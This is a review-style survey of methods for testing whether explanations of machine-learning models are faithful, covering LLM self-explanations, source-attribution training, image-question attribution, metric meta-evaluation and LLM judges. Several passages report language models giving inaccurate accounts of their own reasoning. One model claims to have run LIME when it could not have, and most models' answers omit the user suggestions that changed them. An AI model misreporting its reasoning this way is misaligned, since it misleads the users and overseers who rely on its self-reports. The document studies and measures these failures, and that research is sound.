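Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such self-explanations in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, using a task close to tabular data. The language model reads two database records as text and decides whether they describe the same thing. One record might be "Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS" and the other "Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS". The researchers asked for scores for whole columns, such as the model name, and for single words, such as "D850". They used ten datasets and three models: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of the datasets have 3 to 8 columns,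 and the tenth is an artificial stress test with 105.

Each explanation was scored by removing from 10% to 90% of the features, highest-ranked first, and computing the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. A lower area is better, because removing the most important features first makes performance drop sharply early on. The self-explanations were compared with two methods designed for record matching, LEMON, which adapts LIME, and CERTA. CERTA copies values from other records until the model's decision flips, and scores a column by how often changing it was necessary for the flip.

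Self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32 for columns and between 0.13 and 0.31 for words. LEMON and CERTA stayed below 0.1 at both levels on nearly all the data, with slightly worse results on the stress test. So splitting the columns into words did not noticeably weaken the specialised methods, at least on this measure. Without a random baseline, it is hard to tell how a self-explanation's score of 0.3 compares with chance. Like ERASER's raw scores, the area is also a poor basis for comparing models, because they start from different F1 scores, such as 0.59 for Llama and 0.96 for ChatGPT-5 on one dataset of watches.

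When Teofili and colleagues averaged the word scores within each column, the resulting column ranking often had almost no correlation with the model's own column scores. CERTA did only a little better, with average correlations of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Some disagreement is legitimate, since the right score for a whole can differ from the combined scores of its parts. But a developer who checks only the column scores learns little about the words.

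Self-explanations also changed with the prompt. Three prompts were compared (a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples). Correlations between the column rankings they produced were mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and around 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. With the first two prompts, Claude's explanations were far less faithful when its answer was wrong.

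The researchers then asked the models how they had computed the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, complete with formulas, but in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". LIME needs many runs on altered inputs, but ChatGPT-5 had produced its scores in a single reply. Claude described a rule of thumb that gives columns positive scores if they differ and negative scores if they match. Llama's descriptions varied from record to record.

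The models also proposed edits meant to reverse their decisions. At the column level, 63% to 81% of these edits worked, compared with 82% to 100% for the specialised methods. CERTA's 100% is expected because it searches until an edit works.

Better explanations take more computation, since every altered record requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues therefore use the self-explanations as a first guess. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the features that the three prompts most often rank highly, then uses CERTA or LEMON to search only among those. With CERTA, Ellmer came within about 0.01 of the full search's faithfulness on average. They report a reduction in computation of up to a factor of ten in the abstract, but a factor of ten to a hundred in the results section.

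Self-explanations do better on other tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured whether an observer can predict a model's behaviour on related inputs better after reading its explanation, and found that explanations consistently helped. The two results are compatible, since an explanation such as "I rejected the match because the model numbers differ" can help someone predict the next decision even if the accompanying scores are invented. Randl (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, suggests using self-explanations differently, by sampling several proposed edits from the model and checking each one, so that any edit that passes has been shown to change the prediction. The method took a sixteenth of the time of SHAP on average.

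### Training models to name what changed their answer

A user who suggests an answer may want to know whether the model agreed independently or followed the suggestion. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test with a measurable right answer. Each prompt contains a question and an outside source, such as a user's suggestion or a search result, that points to a particular answer. The model must end its reply with a line that names what it relied on, or "none".

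To determine whether a source influenced the model's answer, the researchers remove it and ask the question four more times. Suppose a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. If at most one of the four new replies is "Sydney", the suggestion counts as influential. If at least three are, or if the model initially rejected the suggestion, it counts as non-influential. If exactly two are, the result is inconclusive and the researchers drop the case.

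There are two kinds of error. An omission leaves out an influential source, and a false attribution credits one that made no difference. The summary score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always names the source, never names it or guesses at random scores 0.5.

Eleven leading commercial models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Most models' explanations usually did not acknowledge the suggestions' influence. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations acknowledged 10% of the suggestions that had influenced its answers, and GPT-6.1-sol's acknowledged 17%. GPT-5 mini's acknowledged 71%, but they also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.53.

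The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own replies and rewrites only the last line to match the result of the removal test. Fine-tuning on these replies raised all four open models on a test of user suggestions:

| Model | Before | After | Omissions after | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
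| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 0.50 after training on shuffled labels, so the gain did not come from learning the format. Training it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning raised the accuracy of that reasoning to 0.74, but the accuracy of the final line, which the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

These scores are less impressive when compared with a trivial rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. That rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder test uses only replies that agree with the suggestion, where the rule scores 0.5. On this test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82 and the 7B DeepSeek model from 0.64 to 0.74. These gains are better evidence that the models learned something about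 their own dependence on the suggestion.

The skill of reporting sources carried over only partly to other kinds of source. Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its score for reporting search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or nothing. Training on four kinds of source helped with two new kinds but barely helped with notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). When a prompt contained two conflicting sources, the model scored 0.75.

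Redundant evidence would be a problem again if two sources agreed. If a user and a search result both point to Sydney, removing either one may not change the answer, so "none" becomes the correct line even if the model would have answered "Canberra" with both removed. Zhou and colleagues tested multiple sources only when they conflicted. Removing the sources together as well as one at a time would catch this case.

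### Pictures with questions

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, and the answer often depends on the combination. Suppose a photograph shows a red car and a blue bicycle, and the question is "What colour is the car?" The model's probability of answering "red" might be:

| | No question | Question |
|---|---|---|
| No picture | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Picture | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The 0.30 from the question alone is a guess, since many cars are red. Removing the picture lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing the question lowers it by 0.85. These drops add up to 1.45, more than the total rise of 0.89 (from 0.01 to 0.90), because both include the same interaction, 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.56. Shapley values split this interaction equally, giving the picture 0.32 and the question 0.57. These add up to 0.89, but they no longer show that neither part is much use alone.

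A heat map over the photograph has the same limitation. It can be faithful for this question but wrong for "What colour is the bicycle?", so researchers who test it by removing objects from the picture have to state which question they held fixed. The model may answer "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" without any picture, and a removal test would then correctly find that the picture hardly mattered.

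Scoring pairs of one image region and one question token would show which regions and tokens affect the output in combination. A 7 × 7 grid and a six-token question give 294 pairs, which is manageable. Ranking regions and tokens in a single list is riskier, because the top 10% of these 55 features is five or six, which could be six patches of background or the entire question.

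## How can the metrics themselves be checked?

There are many metrics for scoring an attribution. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Earlier reviews listed between 10 and 90 metrics.

Metrics in the same group can still behave differently. The review's online catalogue, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), groups infidelity, several correlation scores and a completeness check together because they all compare attribution scores with the effect of changing the input. Infidelity depends on the size of the scores, but the correlations don't. Integrated Gradients passes the completeness check on any network because its formula guarantees that its scores add up to the right total.

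*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces such conflicts to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine their results. Its case study is the adverse action notice, a lender's letter explaining why it refused credit. An applicant who reads "too much debt" might take it to mean that debt lowered the score more than anything else, or that less debt would have changed the decision, and these two claims need different tests.

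There are three ways to check a metric without knowing the true explanation. It should score a good explanation above a deliberately damaged one, its scores should stay steady when the input or the model changes in ways that don't matter, and they should change when the difference does matter.

### Real scores against random scores

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) applied the first check to text classifiers. It begins with a review on which two metrics conflict, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last of four methods on sufficiency, but first on a metric that counts how many tokens must be removed before the prediction flips.

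For each dataset and classifier, they made 8,000 pairs of attributions. One of each pair came from a real method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and the other was random. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the real attribution gets the better score. These are averages over three datasets:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
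| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with the effect of removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the class flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token flips the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and his co-authors recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These metrics are reasonable for comparing methods over a whole dataset, because errors on single texts tend to average out. But random scores did at least as well on about one text in four, so the metrics are a poor basis for checking a single explanation.

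The 8.1% looks worse than chance only because ties count as failures. Removing one token rarely flips a prediction, so the real and random attributions usually both score zero.

The check also assumes that real methods beat random scores, which Integrated Gradients failed to do in some of the removal tests described earlier. Two of the real methods, LIME and word omission, delete words just as comprehensiveness does, which probably helps that metric in this check. A metric that can distinguish LIME from random scores may still not be able to rank LIME against Integrated Gradients.

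### Slight noise and heavy noise

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus for the other two checks. It works as follows:

1. Score the explanations of several attribution methods on a set of images.
2. Add noise to the images, or to the network's weights, that is too slight to change the predicted class. Recompute the explanations and their scores, and repeat this several times.
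3. Do the same with noise heavy enough to change the predicted class.
4. Compute four numbers between 0 and 1, and average them.

The first two numbers are for slight noise. The first is the average p-value of a test for whether the scores have shifted, and the second is the share of attribution methods that keep their rank. The third and fourth are for heavy noise. The third is one minus the average p-value, and the fourth is the share of cases in which the score gets worse.

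Here are the ImageNet results for five of the ten metrics. The ranges cover the two versions of the test, one with noise in the images and the other with noise in the weights.

| Metric | Overall | Ranks kept after slight noise | Scores worse after heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 71–72% | 57–86% |
| Weight randomisation test | 0.70 | 95–97% | 54–72% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 92–94% | 2–45% |
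| Pointing game | 0.54 | 90–94% | 3–20% |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 33–34% | 47–55% |

Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and measures how closely the drop in the model's output correlates with the sum of the removed pixels' attribution scores. In the ImageNet test, which compared only three attribution methods, this metric's rankings were no more consistent than chance after noise that didn't change any predictions. Shuffling three methods at random would leave each in its old place a third of the time.

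The pointing game has the opposite problem: it barely reacts to heavy noise. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the size of the marked objects. If a horse fills most of the picture, even a scrambled heat map will often peak inside the horse's outline. Location metrics reacted more on a dataset with smaller outlines.

No metric reached an overall score of 1. However, if slight noise has no systematic effect, p-values average about 0.5, so even a metric that behaved ideally in every other respect would score only about 0.875.

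The heavy-noise check also seems too strict for faithfulness metrics. MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation on the disrupted network, and the new explanation can accurately describe that network, so a high faithfulness score may be correct.

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. For example, a count of highlighted pixels could be very consistent and have nothing to do with faithfulness. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

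### Language models with edited facts

For text, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance. They edit one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first copy, while "because London is the capital" is faithful only to the second. A working metric should therefore score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one on the first copy.

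Seven metrics for written explanations were tested on four tasks and two models. None beat the 0.50 baseline on every task and model. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer. On fact-checking questions, it scored 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.28 for Gemma-2-9B.

Metrics that measured a change in probability did far better than yes-or-no versions of the same metrics. For the dots metric on Qwen, the probability version scored 0.824 and the yes-or-no version scored 0.008. Much of the difference probably comes from ties again, since a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same score, which the formula counts as a failure.

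The answer key is reliable only if the edits worked. If they did, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was true for fewer than half the pairs on the analogy task, so results from that task are weak evidence about the metrics.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares human labels with a metric that scores written reasoning by the effect of removing steps. The probability that a faithful piece of reasoning scored above an unfaithful one was 0.349, significantly worse than chance. This is probably because a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when some steps are missing, so removing them has little effect. Human labels may partly reflect plausibility, but the result shows why we shouldn't assume that a removal metric tends to score faithful reasoning higher.

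### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 will be positive by chance.

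*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The failures in the weight randomisation test were an early example. The paper demonstrates the problem using a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a small classifier trained on that activity could predict sentiment to some extent.

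After a standard correction for multiple tests, none of the correlations is significant. The small classifier is harder to assess, probably because even a random network passes on some information about which words a sentence contains. Its accuracy is above chance, but it is more useful to compare that accuracy with the result from a random network.

The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should say what they are estimating, test the estimate against an explicit alternative, such as a network with random weights or shuffled labels, and state its uncertainty. More data and more training runs reduce ordinary estimation error, but they don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well, as when either of two pixels is enough for a prediction. In that case the paper recommends reporting all of them.

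### What this would mean for a benchmark table

Suppose a benchmark measures comprehensiveness on 500 film reviews, using a classifier trained five times from different random seeds. With invented figures, the table might look like this:

| Source of the attribution | Average | 95% interval over reviews | Range over five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.28–0.34 | 0.24–0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.24–0.30 | 0.22–0.35 |
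| Integrated Gradients on an untrained copy | 0.20 | 0.17–0.23 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.10–0.14 |

The random row shows the effect of removing arbitrary words. For the row above it, the researchers compute attributions on a copy of the classifier with random weights, then test them on the trained classifier. The copy has learned nothing about sentiment, but its attributions still score 0.20, so only 0.07 of the 0.27 for Integrated Gradients reflects what training added. Testing the copy's attributions on the copy itself would instead measure whether they are faithful to the untrained model, which they may be.

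The researchers compute the intervals by drawing 500 reviews with replacement from the original 500, taking the average, repeating this 1,000 times and keeping the middle 95% of the averages. The intervals account for chance differences in which reviews were chosen but not for randomness in training, so the last column is needed.

LIME and Integrated Gradients have overlapping ranges, so the fair comparison is within each classifier. Even if LIME won on all five classifiers, that could be luck, because one of two equally good methods would win all five 1 time in 16. A benchmark of ten methods has 45 pairs to compare, and about two of them would differ at the 5% level by luck.

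These additions can require little computation. If an attribution beats all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Several of the alternatives require no retraining.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) already reports most of this for tables. It tests SHAP and LIME on sets of models that predict about equally well. It gives bootstrap intervals for some metrics and includes a random attribution, whose faithfulness correlation is about zero. On California house prices, the faithfulness correlation averaged 0.63 for SHAP (0.58 to 0.66 across individual models) and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, the averages were 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. Both methods clearly beat the random attribution, and scores differed much more between datasets than between methods.

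### Language models as judges

A cheaper way to evaluate explanations is to have a language model rate them. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score explanations of tabular models from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. They prompted it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

GPT-5.4's ratings were checked against those of 48 people, who rated explanations of one prediction about a telephone customer. The human and GPT-5.4 averages had a rank correlation of 0.693. That correlation was computed from 32 points, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities, so it mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities, much as M4's correlations mixed differences between methods with differences between models. If people and GPT-5.4 both give high marks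 for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation will be high even if their top-rated explanations differ.

For individual qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. The correlation for faithfulness was 0.80, but with four explanations, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least that high one time in six.

The study is fair evidence that a language model can roughly predict how people will perceive explanations. Such predictions are useful for screening wording and layout before a user study. Fleischhauer and colleagues present the method as a complement to human evaluation, not a replacement.

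GPT-5.4's rating can't establish whether the model used the features that an explanation names. Suppose two neural networks reject the same loan application, one because of the applicant's debt and the other because of their postcode, but both explanations name debt. GPT-5.4 would receive identical prompts, containing the task, the type of model, the attribution method, the prediction and some of the applicant's details, so it would have no basis for rating the explanations differently, although only one is faithful.

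The results fit this argument. For SHAP and LIME, GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only −0.127 with a removal test. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in these ratings. Since the prompt names the method, the ratings may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. The ratings did correlate with stability, at up to 0.75, but SHAP was generally more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could produce that correlation by itself.

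Human raters who see only the explanation can't judge its faithfulness either, so better agreement with them wouldn't solve the problem. A language model could provide evidence about faithfulness by using the explanation to predict the classifier's output on edited inputs, because researchers can check those predictions by running the classifier.

### What to report when data types differ

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Four kinds of information matter most in a comparison between tables, text and images. A study that used KernelSHAP on all three might report:

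| | Loan table | Film review | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and grouping | 23 columns | Words, each treated as one feature | 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels |
| Replacement value | Values from other applicants | Mask token | Blurred copy of the photograph |
| Output explained | Log-odds of "will repay" | Log-odds of "positive" | Log-odds of "horse" |
| Method settings | 2,000 samples, five seeds | 2,000 samples, five seeds | 2,000 samples, five seeds |

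The first row should also say whether the researchers dropped signs, smoothed the scores or rescaled them before scoring or display.

A feature's measured importance can depend on whether the study uses probabilities or log-odds. Suppose removing a feature lowers the log-odds by 2.3. If the classifier starts at a probability of 0.999, the probability falls only to 0.99. If it starts at 0.76, it falls to 0.24. Measuring probabilities could therefore make a very confident image classifier's features seem less important than those of a less confident loan model, even when removing them changes the log-odds equally.

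A long review needs far more samples than a small table, so using the same settings for both isn't always fair. It also helps to report how much the scores change between seeds.

The checklist also includes at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both explain the same output and use the same features. They then recommend comparing the methods' replacement values and rerunning each method with a larger budget to see how much of the gap is sampling error. A difference counts as a real disagreement between the methods only if it remains after all these steps.
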